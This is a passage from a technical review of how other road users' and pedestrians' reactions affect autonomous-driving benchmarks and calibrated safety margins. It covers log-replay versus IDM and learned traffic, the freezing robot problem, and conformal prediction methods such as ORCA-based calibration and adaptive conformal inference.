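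Switching from IDM to SMART traffic lowered nearly all scores, on average by 5.2 points for imitation planners, 3.3 for hybrids and 2.0 for rule-based planners. CaRL and PDM-Closed tied for first under IDM, but CaRL leads by one point under SMART. On Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenarios, CaRL was nine points ahead under IDM and eight under SMART. A developer choosing the best planner from these two tests would have made nearly the same choice with either kind of traffic.

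Results were very different for lane changes in dense traffic. PlanTF led with 74 points among IDM cars but fell to 42 among SMART cars, while CaRL fell from 66 to 29. A planner that itself follows the IDM formula moved from fourth place to first, although its score also fell, from 63 to 53. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that the lane change was often impossible and that rule-based planners did not attempt it. There were only ten scenarios at this density, so each can move a score by up to ten points, but drops of more than 30 points are hard to attribute to chance.

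### Learned traffic models disagree

A month later, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars with a different learned model, a diffusion network. They tested several of the same planners on the same hard scenarios, which allows a direct comparison:

| Score on Test14-hard | IDM (Hagedorn and colleagues) | SMART | IDM (Peng and colleagues) | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
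| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two studies' scores with IDM traffic differ by at most a point. With learned traffic, Diffusion Planner's score falls by five points in one study and rises by seven in the other. In the second study, PDM-Hybrid, a relative of PDM-Closed, drops from 76 to 67, and Diffusion Planner replaces it in first place.

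Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic inflates the scores of rule-based planners and that their benchmark, nuPlan-R, is fairer to learned ones. In nuPlan-R, only the vehicles that interact most with the planner's car react, and all others repeat the recording. The human driver's recorded path scores 86 in this traffic. On a set of ordinary scenarios it scores 94, the same as under pure replay on Val14, and Diffusion Planner and PlanTF come within two points of their Val14 replay scores. The scenario sets differ. However, the pattern suggests that the simulated drivers stay close to what the recorded ones did, which would favour planners trained to imitate the recording.

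The scoring formula may also contribute. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some nuPlan-style sub-scores compare the car with the human driver's log. Following the log makes less sense as the traffic departs from the recording, so these sub-scores then penalise good driving as well as bad driving.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in more kinds of traffic, using 1,000 scenarios selected for heavy interaction. One of its planners, trained by reinforcement learning among copies of itself, scored 59.5 among such copies, 48.5 among SMART cars, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 under log replay, where it caused the most collisions. It presumably did worst under replay because replayed cars never make room for a pushy driver. SMART, used as a planner, did best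 under replay, scoring 37.7 against 27.7 among IDM cars. The reinforcement-learning planner therefore led SMART by 19 points among IDM cars but by only about one under replay. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed beat both planners in every kind of traffic. Only the researchers' hybrid of PDM-Closed and the reinforcement-learning planner did better.

### The case for recorded traffic

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for planners that work directly from camera images, shows why developers still choose replay. A camera recording contains only what was visible from the recorded car's position. Once the planner steers elsewhere, the simulator has to generate new images, and NAVSIM's developers judged the existing methods too inaccurate or too slow. The planner therefore sees real images once and commits to a path for four seconds. The simulator moves the car along this path while other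 road users follow their recorded paths. The developers assume that the planner's actions do "not affect the future behavior of other agents", and call this a strong assumption.

To check whether the shortcut ranks planners sensibly, NAVSIM's developers scored 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners both with it and in full 15-second nuPlan simulations. For all five types of planner, the NAVSIM score agreed better with the full simulation than nuPlan's older score did, which measures the distance from the human driver's path. Extending NAVSIM's horizon from four seconds to eight improved agreement further. The full simulations used replayed traffic by default, so this comparison mostly tested the effects of the short horizon and of showing planners the images only once. Replacing the replayed cars with IDM cars made little difference, but the developers did not try learned traffic.

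The benchmark's developers acknowledge that a high score does not guarantee good driving in a full simulation, because it covers neither how other traffic reacts to the planner nor how small errors build up over time. Since rear-end collisions don't count, ignoring traffic behind the car also has little effect on the score. The developers strongly recommend additional tests in simulators such as CARLA. A second version of the benchmark, which builds on *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), has the planner plan again using images rendered in advance from positions the car might have reached. *CodeWAM* (2026) describes the traffic in its hardest test set as reactive.

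In return, NAVSIM takes little compute and gives the same planner the same score every time, which helped when 143 teams entered its first competition. Its traffic is also realistic as long as the planner drives roughly as the recorded person did. *REINS* (2026), a study of a motion planner, left its motorway recordings unchanged so that the traffic would reflect human behaviour "rather than a simulator's". As a check, it switched cars within 50 m of the planner's car to IDM once they interacted with it. The planner's collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% and its strongest competitor's from 12.8% to 15.4%, which left the ranking unchanged.

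Simulated drivers also introduce errors. SMART's forecasts of nuPlan traffic are off by an average of 0.75 m over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for IDM, but this measures how well a model reproduces what people did, while a reactive test depends on what they would have done if the planner's car had driven differently. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested the two separately. When the planner's car departed from the recording, replayed traffic hit it often and learned traffic much less, but the models that best reproduced the recordings were not always those that reacted best. Imitation gives a model few examples of how people respond to driving unlike that in its data. Hagedorn and colleagues also made SMART repeatable by always choosing its most probable movement, so their planners never met a driver who reacted unusually.

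### Forecast errors on a dataset and in traffic

Safety margins depend on forecast errors, which researchers usually measure in a way that resembles log replay, by averaging a predictor's error over a fixed dataset. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked whether this average indicates how well a car will drive with that predictor. The forecast is part of the car's policy π, so when other road users react, each predictor faces its own traffic distribution D(π), whereas a dataset presents the same traffic to every predictor.

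They trained ten predictors, from a constant-velocity rule to large neural networks, on scenarios from SUMMIT, a simulator with interacting vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Two were too slow to use for driving. They tested each of the other eight in 50 scenarios with each of two planners: RVO, a simple planner that avoids collisions with the forecast paths, and DESPOT, a more sophisticated one that allows for uncertainty and for other people's reactions. Driving performance was the average of scores for safety, speed and comfort.

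With the RVO planner, predictors' errors on the dataset had no significant correlation with driving performance. With DESPOT, predictors with larger dataset errors tended to drive better. Errors measured during the drives agreed much better with performance. Using them instead of dataset errors moved the correlation coefficient by 0.77 out of a total gap of 1.00 with RVO, and by 1.16 out of 1.65 with DESPOT. If the total gap is the distance to −1, a perfect correlation between larger errors and worse driving, which fits the description, the coefficients went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from about 0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT.

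Tran and colleagues conclude that this effect accounts for 77% of the disparity with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. These percentages are not shares of a whole, because with RVO the use of several alternative forecasts instead of one also accounts for 70% on the same scale. With only eight predictors, a correlation coefficient has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the DESPOT result is weak on its own. Prediction speed also mattered when the simulator ran in real time. The constant-velocity rule, which needs a millisecond, then led to better driving than every neural network.

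The negative half of the finding has some independent support. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared seven driving systems and found no correlation between how far each system's planned path was from the recorded human path and its driving score in CARLA. It did not measure errors in forecasts of other people's movements.

### What a replay test can say about a guarantee

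Suppose an engineer calibrates a margin on some recordings and tests the controller on others by log replay. If the predictor uses only the past movements of the other road users, its errors in the test do not depend on what the car does, so she would measure exactly the same coverage with a reckless planner. The test can reveal a programming mistake or recordings that were less independent than she thought, but not a policy-induced distribution shift. A measured coverage of 90% is therefore no evidence that people ignore the car. The number of collisions does depend on the planner, but it is subject to the two errors from the braking example.

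The rescoring studies support the concern about reactions, but they don't measure how much reactions weaken a guarantee, because none of them calibrated a margin or reported coverage. A planner's score mixes safety with progress and comfort, so a drop of four points can't be converted into lost coverage. Some scores also rise under one of the two learned traffic models and fall under the other. Tran and colleagues come closer because they measured forecast errors, but they report how these errors correlate with driving performance, whereas coverage depends on how often an error exceeds the margin.

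Most of the evidence also concerns drivers. In the simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues used, pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths in every test, even those with reactive traffic.

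## Robots in crowds: the freezing robot and simulated reactions

Pedestrians often make room for a robot, and a planner that ignores this can be too cautious to move at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People's reactions could make a margin too small at the crossing, but in a crowd they would help the robot, so the no-influence assumption mainly limits the robot's mobility there.

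### How a crowd blocks every path

A planner that forecasts each person separately becomes less certain the further it looks ahead. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows this with a Kalman filter, a standard method that describes a person's position by a best estimate and a covariance matrix Σ, which measures the uncertainty around it. Until new observations arrive, the covariance follows

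Σ_{t+1} = A Σ_t Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ,

where A is the motion model, for example walking at constant velocity, W is the variance of the person's random accelerations, and F describes how those accelerations enter the motion. Every step adds the second term, so the region that the robot has to avoid keeps growing.

Suppose the robot and each person have a radius of 0.4 m, and two people approach side by side with their centres 2.4 m apart. A robot midway between them is 1.2 m from each centre. It needs 0.8 m plus the margin, so it can pass if the margin is at most 0.4 m. If the margin is 0.2 m for the next half second but 0.6 m for two seconds ahead, the planner treats the gap as open now but closed by the time the robot gets there. In a dense crowd, the planner rules out every gap in this way.

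Many researchers therefore tried to improve the individual forecasts. Some built more accurate models of how people walk. Others held the uncertainty at the level of the measurement noise, on the grounds that the robot will soon replan with fresh observations anyway. Trautman accepts that this works in sparse crowds. To show that it can't work in general, he supposes that the planner knows all n paths z̄⁽¹⁾, …, z̄⁽ⁿ⁾ in advance. The cost of a robot path f_R is then

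J(f_R) = c(f_R, z̄⁽¹⁾, …, z̄⁽ⁿ⁾),

where c adds up the length of the path and penalties for collisions. The floor area is fixed and so are the paths, so more people leave less free space, and the lowest achievable cost rises until no free path is left. Adding uncertainty spreads each person over a larger area, which can only make things worse.

Suppose the two people in the example walk 1.5 m apart. The gap between their bodies is 0.7 m and the robot is 0.8 m wide, so even a planner with perfect forecasts has to go around them. But the robot would fit if each person moved 5 cm outward.

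These forecasts are perfect only for people who ignore the robot. If the two people would in fact step aside, a forecast that included their response to each possible robot path would show a gap. The argument is therefore against forecasts that leave out the robot, however accurate they are otherwise. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also concludes that a robot needs to model how it and the people around it jointly avoid each other.

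### A joint forecast for the robot and the people

Trautman considers two ways to include people's reactions. One is to forecast their paths f given the robot's path, with a conditional distribution p(f | z, f_R), where z stands for the observations so far. He rejects this because the planner could then pick any path and count on everyone to give way, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He prefers to treat the robot as one more walker and forecast everyone together:

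p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f) · ∏ p(f_i | z_i)

The product runs over the robot and all the people, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each factor p(f_i | z_i) is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth paths, fitted to that walker's observed positions and likely destination. The interaction potential ψ links them. For every pair of walkers and every time step it contains a factor

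1 − a · exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, and a and h are constants. With a = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the walkers are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Joint paths that lead to a collision therefore become very improbable, while those on which everyone shifts slightly keep most of their probability.

To use this distribution, the planner draws sample paths from the individual Gaussian processes and weights them by ψ. It looks for the most probable joint path, starts the robot along its part of that path, and recalculates when new observations arrive. With the two people 1.5 m apart, it can now find a joint path on which they move aside slightly and the robot passes between them. If one of them does not move, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around. Trautman reports seeing this in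 his experiments.

In those experiments, a robot crossed a Caltech dining hall among real people at busy times, over 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, a version of the joint model that allows for several destinations did about as well as humans who steered the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version, and twice as often as the basic joint model. A purely reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

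The no-influence assumption also made the robot somewhat less safe, because a planner that finds no way through may choose an extreme detour instead of stopping. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, even though the people were walking between one another.

Stopping also has side effects. According to Caltech, Trautman found that passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose, but once it paused, people began to harass it, and the crowd that gathered could keep it from moving again. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that a robot changes the distribution D(π) of people's trajectories even when it freezes for safety.

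Some methods reduce freezing without relying on people to cooperate. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) have the robot predict where it might freeze or get in people's way and steer around that zone early, which helps only if another route is available. They report that the method reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios, in tests that included real robots.

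The joint model does not bound the probability of a collision. Its potential ψ is an assumption about how people and robots share the work of avoiding each other, and Trautman did not calibrate it to a chosen failure rate.

### Calibrating on simulated people

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) aim to account for people's reactions to a robot while keeping a calibrated margin. They object that Lindemann and colleagues calibrate on simulated crowds without a robot, although people react differently to a robot than to each other. Their own method simulates people's reactions to each plan before the robot carries it out.

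The simulator is ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance). For each pair of walkers, ORCA determines which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, finds the smallest change that avoids it, and assigns half of that change to each walker. If two people need a relative sideways velocity of 0.2 m/s to miss each other, each contributes 0.1 m/s. Each neighbour rules out a half-plane of possible velocities, and the walker uses linear programming to choose the permitted velocity closest to the one that leads straight to its goal.

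At each decision, the robot goes through the following steps:

1. A neural network, the Gumbel Social Transformer, forecasts everyone's positions for the next five time steps (1.25 seconds) from the past positions of the people and the robot.
2. The MPC planner makes a first plan with a margin of zero, as if the forecasts were exact.
3. The simulator starts from the current positions, moves the robot along this plan and lets ORCA people react to it. It does this several times with random goals for the people, because the robot doesn't know where they are going.
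4. The program cuts the simulated episodes into overlapping windows and runs the predictor on each. For every look-ahead time τ, it pools the errors of all N people in all M windows, sorts them and takes the ⌈(1−α)NM⌉-th smallest as the margin r^τ.
5. The planner makes a new plan that keeps the robot at least r^τ plus the two body radii from each forecast position.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, each time with reactions to the latest plan, until plan and margins agree or the program reaches an iteration limit.

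The repetition could go back and forth for ever. Suppose the first plan passes close in front of a pedestrian. The simulated pedestrians dodge, the errors are large, and with the resulting wide margin the second plan goes behind. Now they hardly react, the margin shrinks, and the third plan goes in front again. To damp such oscillations, Huang and colleagues add a term to the planner's cost:

Σ ‖x^τ − g‖² + 5 Σ ‖v^{τ+1} − v^τ‖² + 0.5 Σ ‖x^τ − x_prev^τ‖²

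The first sum penalises distance from the goal g and the second penalises changes of velocity v. The third, which is new, penalises distance between the planned positions x and those of the previous plan. If only the first and third sums mattered, each planned position would move two thirds of the way from its old place to the place it would otherwise take.

When the new plan equals the previous one, the third sum and its gradient are both zero, so a plan that has stopped changing is also locally optimal without the term. A plan on the other side of the pedestrian may still be better, but the penalty makes the controller less likely to switch to it. The penalty cannot prevent every jump, because the margins are hard constraints and the plan has to change if a larger margin rules out the old one.

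### Reactions enlarge the margin but do not move the forecast

The program makes its forecasts once, in step 1, and the repetition changes only the margins around them, which limits what the method can do about freezing. Suppose that simulated people always step half a metre to the same side to make way for the robot. Trautman's joint model would move the forecast by half a metre and let the robot use the space they have left. Huang and colleagues' method records an error of half a metre and enlarges the forbidden circle in every direction, so it also covers that space.

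Some planners respond to forecast errors with larger margins. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When to Adapt* that a pedestrian who yields also deviates from the forecast, but makes the robot's path easier.

The two people walking 1.5 m apart also remain an obstacle because, unless the predictor already forecasts that they will separate, even the plan with zero margin goes around them. The simulator then produces only their reactions to a robot that goes around, so the planner never learns that they would have let it through.

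### The experiments

Huang and colleagues ran 100 simulated test cases for each setting, with 5, 10, 15 or 20 people who followed ORCA and reacted to each other and to the robot. They compared their method with the fixed margins of Lindemann and colleagues, two versions of a method that adjusts its margins online from recent errors, and a robot that itself follows ORCA. They allowed a failure probability of α = 0.05 for each look-ahead time, so by the union bound a person should stay within the margins for all five steps at least 75% of the time.

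The results for ten people were:

| Method | Runs without collision | Time to goal | Intrusion | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot follows ORCA | 99% | 17.5 s | 26% | – |
| *Robot carries out five steps, then replans* | | | | |
| Fixed margins | 99% | 11.4 s | 17% | 85% |
| Online margins, averaged over people | 99% | 11.6 s | 16% | 89% |
| Online margins, worst case | 98% | 11.7 s | 16% | 91% |
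| Simulated reactions, three iterations | 98% | 11.1 s | 15% | 93% |
| *Robot replans after every step* | | | | |
| Fixed margins | 100% | 11.3 s | 16% | 82% |
| Online margins, averaged over people | 98% | 11.6 s | 15% | 91% |
| Online margins, worst case | 96% | 13.0 s | 14% | 96% |
| Simulated reactions, three iterations | 97% | 11.3 s | 14% | 90% |

Intrusion is the share of time steps at which the robot's position overlaps with a place where someone will actually be within the next 1.25 seconds.

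When the robot carried out five steps at a time, simulated reactions gave the highest coverage and the shortest time to the goal at all four crowd sizes. The advantage over online adjustment was clearest with five people, where its worst-case version often fell below 75% coverage in individual runs. Online adjustment has to collect errors during the drive, and five people yield few of them, whereas a simulator can generate as many as needed before the robot moves.

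Higher coverage did not lead to fewer collisions. With the fixed margins, which Huang and colleagues criticise for ignoring reactions, the robot had one fewer collision under five-step execution and three fewer when it replanned at every step. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in 100 runs. But the experiment gives no evidence that the new margins made the robot safer, and coverage with the fixed margins also stayed above the required 75%.

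Huang and colleagues attribute the lower coverage of the fixed margins to calibration without a robot. That is plausible, but their simulator also starts from everyone's current positions, so its margins adapt to how crowded the scene is at that moment, while the fixed margins stay the same. Simulating the same scene without the robot would have separated the two effects.

Coverage stayed at 93% with one, three or ten iterations, and with anywhere from 2 to 64 simulated episodes. Huang and colleagues report that, with suitable settings, the method can replan every 1.25 seconds, or even every 0.25 seconds, and fits in the memory of an ordinary 8 GB graphics card.

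### What the guarantee covers

The paper's safety theorem assumes that the repetition has converged and that the planner has found a solution. The probability that the robot touches nobody during the next T_pred steps is then at least

1 − α · N · T_pred.

With the tested values α = 0.05 and T_pred = 5, this bound is 1 − 0.25N, where N is the number of people. It is −0.25 for five people and −4 for twenty, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the tested crowds. The 75% bound in the experiments applies to one person at a time.

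To guarantee 95% safety among ten people, α would have to be 0.001, and computing a finite margin would require at least 999 errors. The simulator can produce that many, but a margin that covers 99.9% of errors is larger than one that covers 95%, so the planner would find a path less often. The guarantee would still cover only the next 1.25 seconds of a journey that takes about 11 seconds.

The proof also requires the pooled errors and the next real error to be exchangeable, which Huang and colleagues assume without arguing for it. Overlapping windows from one episode raise the same problem as the short samples cut from one recording at the crossing.

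Pooling over people may do more harm. Suppose that one of ten people is close to the robot and has to dodge, while the other nine walk undisturbed and their errors are smaller. The nearby person accounts for a tenth of all errors, including the largest 5% of the pool. The margin then covers 95% of the pooled errors but only half of the errors for the one person the robot might hit. The proof applies the 95% to each person separately, which would be correct only if all ten were interchangeable. The coverage figures in the table are also averaged over people, so they don't show this difference.

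A much smaller flaw is that the margin formula uses NM where the usual rule has NM + 1, so with 200 errors it guarantees 94.5% instead of 95%.

The program must also converge, which it may not do. With one iteration, the robot carries out its second plan, but the margins describe how people would react to the first. The same mismatch can remain when the program reaches a limit of three or ten iterations, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often the plan and margins agreed. The nearly identical results for one, three and ten iterations suggest that the mismatch was small in these tests. Other researchers have worked out conditions under which repeated calibration converges, but Huang and colleagues prove none for their procedure.

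The robot doesn't need full convergence. It could simulate the reactions to its final plan once more and check that the new margins are no larger than those the plan already respects. If they are no larger, the plan is safe enough for the simulated people, even if another round would change it.

When the margins block every path, the planner has no solution, and the robot falls back on its most recent feasible plan. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the robot follows that plan for more than five steps. They suggest adjusting the failure probability depending on whether the planner can find a solution. This would get the robot moving again by accepting a higher risk where space is tightest.

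### From simulated people to real ones

Even if all of these conditions hold, the margin is valid only for people who behave like ORCA. Huang and colleagues replace the no-influence assumption with the assumption that the simulator reproduces people's reactions well enough for the simulated and real errors to have the same distribution. This is more realistic, but it still requires the simulator to model a reaction that is unknown. If the real and simulated errors are distributed differently, coverage can fall, as with any distribution shift, and measuring the drop would require observing real people near the robot.

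The experiments could not test this, because ORCA also moved the people in the test cases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is probably why a single iteration was enough. They expect real crowds to require more. But further iterations only bring the plan into agreement with the simulated people. If real people hesitate or come closer out of curiosity, which ORCA's simulated people never do, the iterations will still converge on a margin fitted to the simulated behavior.

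The paper's best argument for the simulator is that other researchers have trained navigation policies among simulated pedestrians controlled by ORCA and then used them successfully on real robots. This shows that ORCA is realistic enough for learning useful behaviour. But a calibrated margin depends on the largest few per cent of the errors, and a simulator can get ordinary encounters right while missing the unusual ones.

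An experiment by Santjoko and colleagues gives an idea of how much a wrong assumption about reactions can reduce a robot's success rate. They trained a navigation policy among simulated people who moved according to ORCA and all reacted to the robot, then tested it in five kinds of simulated crowd with 20 people. In a crowd that reacted as in training, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 99.2% of runs. In the other four, people followed nearly the same rules, but some or all of them ignored the robot at least part of the time. The reported averages imply a success rate of about 77% in those four crowds. A policy that estimated who was reactive and adapted to them averaged 96% over all five. These policies learn from rewards and do not have to respect a hard margin, so we can't assume that Huang and colleagues' planner would show the same drop.

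Recognising who will react is harder outside the simulator. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, Santjoko and colleagues' estimator reached a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. In their trials with a physical robot, they decided in advance which people counted as reactive, so the robot did not have to estimate this.

Huang and colleagues have not tested their method with real people and leave that to future work. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, did run a navigation policy with calibrated error regions on a physical robot. Their robot does not simulate people's reactions, but adjusts the regions based on its observed forecast errors.

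## Error bounds adjusted while the robot moves

A robot that has no simulator of people's reactions can still measure the effect of those reactions. Shortly after it forecasts a pedestrian's position, it measures the forecast's error, and it can widen its margin if the errors grow. Adaptive conformal prediction is a rule for adjusting the margin this way with a guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for data whose distribution changes over time, such as stock prices. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) built it into a model predictive controller much like the earlier one by Lindemann and colleagues. The new controller sets its margins from errors observed earlier in the same drive, so it needs no calibration recordings.

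### How the margin grows after a miss

At each step, the robot sorts its recent forecast errors and applies the usual quantile rule, but with a working level α_t in place of the fixed failure probability α. It then updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a hit raises the level by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045, so nine hits cancel one miss.

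Suppose the robot keeps its latest 100 errors and the level is 0.1. The margin is then the 91st smallest error. After one miss, the level is 0.055 and the margin is the 96th smallest error. After a second, the margin is the largest error. A third miss in a row takes the level below zero, and the rule then makes the region infinite. This rules out another miss but also leaves the planner without a path.

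The robot must wait longer to measure the errors of forecasts further ahead. The one-second forecast error it can measure now comes from a forecast it made a second ago, perhaps before the pedestrian had noticed the robot. Dixit and colleagues use these delayed errors for planning, but their guarantee relies only on the one-step margins.

### A guarantee without exchangeability

Gibbs and Candès prove their guarantee by counting. If M is the number of misses in T steps, adding up all the updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + η(Tα − M), or

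M/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (ηT).

The level cannot drift far. Below 0 the region is infinite, so the next step is a hit and the level rises. Above 1 the region is empty, so the next step is a miss and the level falls. It therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η, and

|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + η) / (ηT).

For a target miss rate of 0.1, a starting level of 0.1, η = 0.05 and 200 steps, the right-hand side is 0.95/10 = 0.095, so the average miss rate may differ from the target by up to 9.5 percentage points. Most of this allowed difference is below the target, which is harmless. Dixit and colleagues bound the two directions separately, and the miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α_1 + η)/(ηT), which is 0.015 here. The robot will therefore have between 1 and 23 misses in 200 steps, compared with a target of 20.

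The result depends strongly on the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of η = 0.005 for daily stock prices and averaged coverage over 500 trading days. With that step size, the upper bound on the miss rate for a 200-step drive is 20.5%.

This argument uses no probability distribution. Split conformal prediction needs exchangeability because it infers the next error's rank from past errors. The rule here instead responds to every miss, and the bound holds for any sequence of movements, including those of pedestrians who react to the car or deliberately try to evade its forecasts. The margin doesn't have to settle to a fixed value, and the bound still holds if a wider margin changes how the car drives and people then walk differently.

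This largely removes the no-influence assumption, although Dixit and colleagues' notation can suggest otherwise. They draw the other agents' trajectories from a single distribution D, as Lindemann and colleagues did, but "allow the distribution D to depend on x", the robot's trajectory. They give the example of a pedestrian who changes behaviour when a car comes too close, and call their work a step towards a framework that can adapt to such changes. However, they give up the guarantee for the whole drive. With a failure probability of 0.1, Lindemann and colleagues' theorem limits violations to at most one drive in ten, while the new one allows violations in about a tenth of the steps of every drive.

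### Misses that come together

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee. That guarantee may be enough for daily forecasts, but when a car passes a pedestrian, the margin must hold during the few seconds when they are close.

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb for 178 steps and the forecasts are exact. The error stays within the margin at every step, so the level climbs from 0.1 to 0.99, while the margin is zero. Then the car slows down, the pedestrian takes this as a sign that he can cross, and the forecast error grows at every step as he speeds up. Each miss lowers the level by only 0.045, so the margin can be too small for 22 steps in a row. Over 200 steps, that is a miss rate of 11%, which the guarantee permits. At 20 steps per second, the misses fill the last 1.1 seconds of a ten-second run,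 when the pedestrian is in front of the car.

A much smaller target doesn't solve the problem. With α = 0.001 and η = 0.05, a single miss lowers the level from 0.001 to about −0.049, and each hit raises it by only 0.00005, so the region would stay infinite for at least 979 steps, or 49 seconds.

An engineer could limit the clusters of misses by capping the level at its starting value of 0.1. The upper bound on misses still holds, because the cap can only widen the margin. The bound also now applies from any starting point in the drive, so any 22 consecutive steps contain at most five misses. However, the robot will be more cautious than the target requires, because quiet periods can no longer narrow the margin by raising the level above 0.1.

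The update also does not depend on how far a pedestrian goes outside the region. A miss of one centimetre lowers the level as much as a miss of one metre.

### Tests on a pendulum and on recorded pedestrians

Dixit and colleagues first illustrated the margins on a double pendulum, whose chaotic motion is hard to forecast. With a target miss rate of 10%, the one-step regions missed the four position coordinates between 0.94% and 2.36% of the time. They attribute these low rates to small step sizes, which make the level adapt slowly, but found that larger ones made the regions fluctuate strongly. They used nine step sizes in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.08, and weighted them by recent performance. In their planning experiment, a drone had to avoid a flying frisbee. Neither the pendulum nor the frisbee responds to a robot's plans, so the experiments test how the method handles changing forecast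 errors, but not how it handles reactions to the robot.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a robot that is unsure of its own position. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such a robot as choosing actions based on a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The planner simulates many possible action sequences and uses a filter, called a shield, to prune those that could lead into a pedestrian's prediction region within three steps.

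The robot crossed a grid among 35 to 200 pedestrians who followed recorded paths from three public datasets. It had to stay half a grid cell away from everyone at least 95% of the time. On average over 100 runs per setting, it kept this distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time with the adaptive regions, 93.1% to 96.9% with a shield that treated the forecasts as exact, and 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield. In the densest scene, the adaptive shield raised the travel time from 39.6 to 74.3 seconds.

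In the same scene, the robot met its time-average target, at 95.1%, but its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged a quarter of a cell, half the required distance. Given the reported spread, most runs must have included a violation, so meeting the target on average does not mean that a given run was free of violations.

The update rule probably contributed little to these results. Sheng and colleagues used the last 30 errors and a step size of 0.0008. At the target level of 0.05, the margin is the largest of the 30 errors. Lowering it to the second largest would take more than 360 hits in a row, and making it infinite would take 24 misses in quick succession. The margin changed during a run mainly because new errors replaced old ones in the window. Their theorem also assumes the same distribution D for every policy. The pedestrians were recordings, so they could not have reacted to the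 robot.

### Keeping the planner from getting stuck

The proof uses infinite regions, but they are a problem in practice. *CoCoNav*, the crowd-navigation method whose predictor was trained on street recordings with no robot present, changes both the update and the planner to avoid infinite regions.

The method updates the margin directly, in metres, rather than a quantile level. Each miss adds a fixed amount to the margin, and each hit subtracts a smaller amount. A second term grows with the total excess of misses so far and becomes infinite only when that excess is large. Engineers call this combination a proportional-integral controller, and thermostats and cruise controls use the same principle.

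The planner treats the margins as penalties, so it always produces a path. A separate check then tests whether the path respects every margin. If it doesn't, the robot tries a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down, stopping or turning while braking. If all of them fail the check, it brakes anyway and records the step as uncertified. The theorem counts these steps openly:

average violation rate ≤ δ + r_T + share of uncertified steps + share of steps with an untracked pedestrian

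Here δ is the target miss rate, and r_T is a term that shrinks very slowly, roughly as 1/log T, as the number of steps T grows. If the constant that sets when the second term becomes infinite is 1, r_T is still about 0.31 after 200 steps, compared with 0.015 in the earlier example. The method tolerates more misses before it gives up on finding a path, which weakens its finite-time guarantee. The experiments' metrics also omit the share of uncertified steps, so readers can't work out what the bound guarantees in practice.

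The score also makes the robot more cautious, because it is the square root of the sum of all pedestrians' squared errors. If twelve people are each 10 cm from their forecast positions, the score is about 35 cm, and the robot applies a margin based on such scores to each person.

In simulation, the robot crossed a 10 m square with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians who walked towards it, across its path or in random directions. Over ten trials per setting, CoCoNav reached the goal in at least 80% and collided in at most 10%. A planner based on Dixit and colleagues' method rarely collided but was often too slow. With eight oncoming pedestrians, it took 102 seconds on average, compared with CoCoNav's 39, and never arrived within the time limit.

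A second experiment isolated the update rule by changing only the calibration. Eight pedestrians walked in random directions:

| Calibration | Reached the goal | Collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive quantile level | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Proportional term only | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
| Proportional and integral terms | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

The direct update clearly kept the robot moving, but whether it was as safe is uncertain, because the collision rates differ by only one run in ten. CoCoNav's own collision rate in this setting varied by the same amount, from 10% in the main comparison to 20% here. Its developers also ran it on a four-legged robot, but they do not specify whether the simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot, so the results can't be counted as a test of their reactions.

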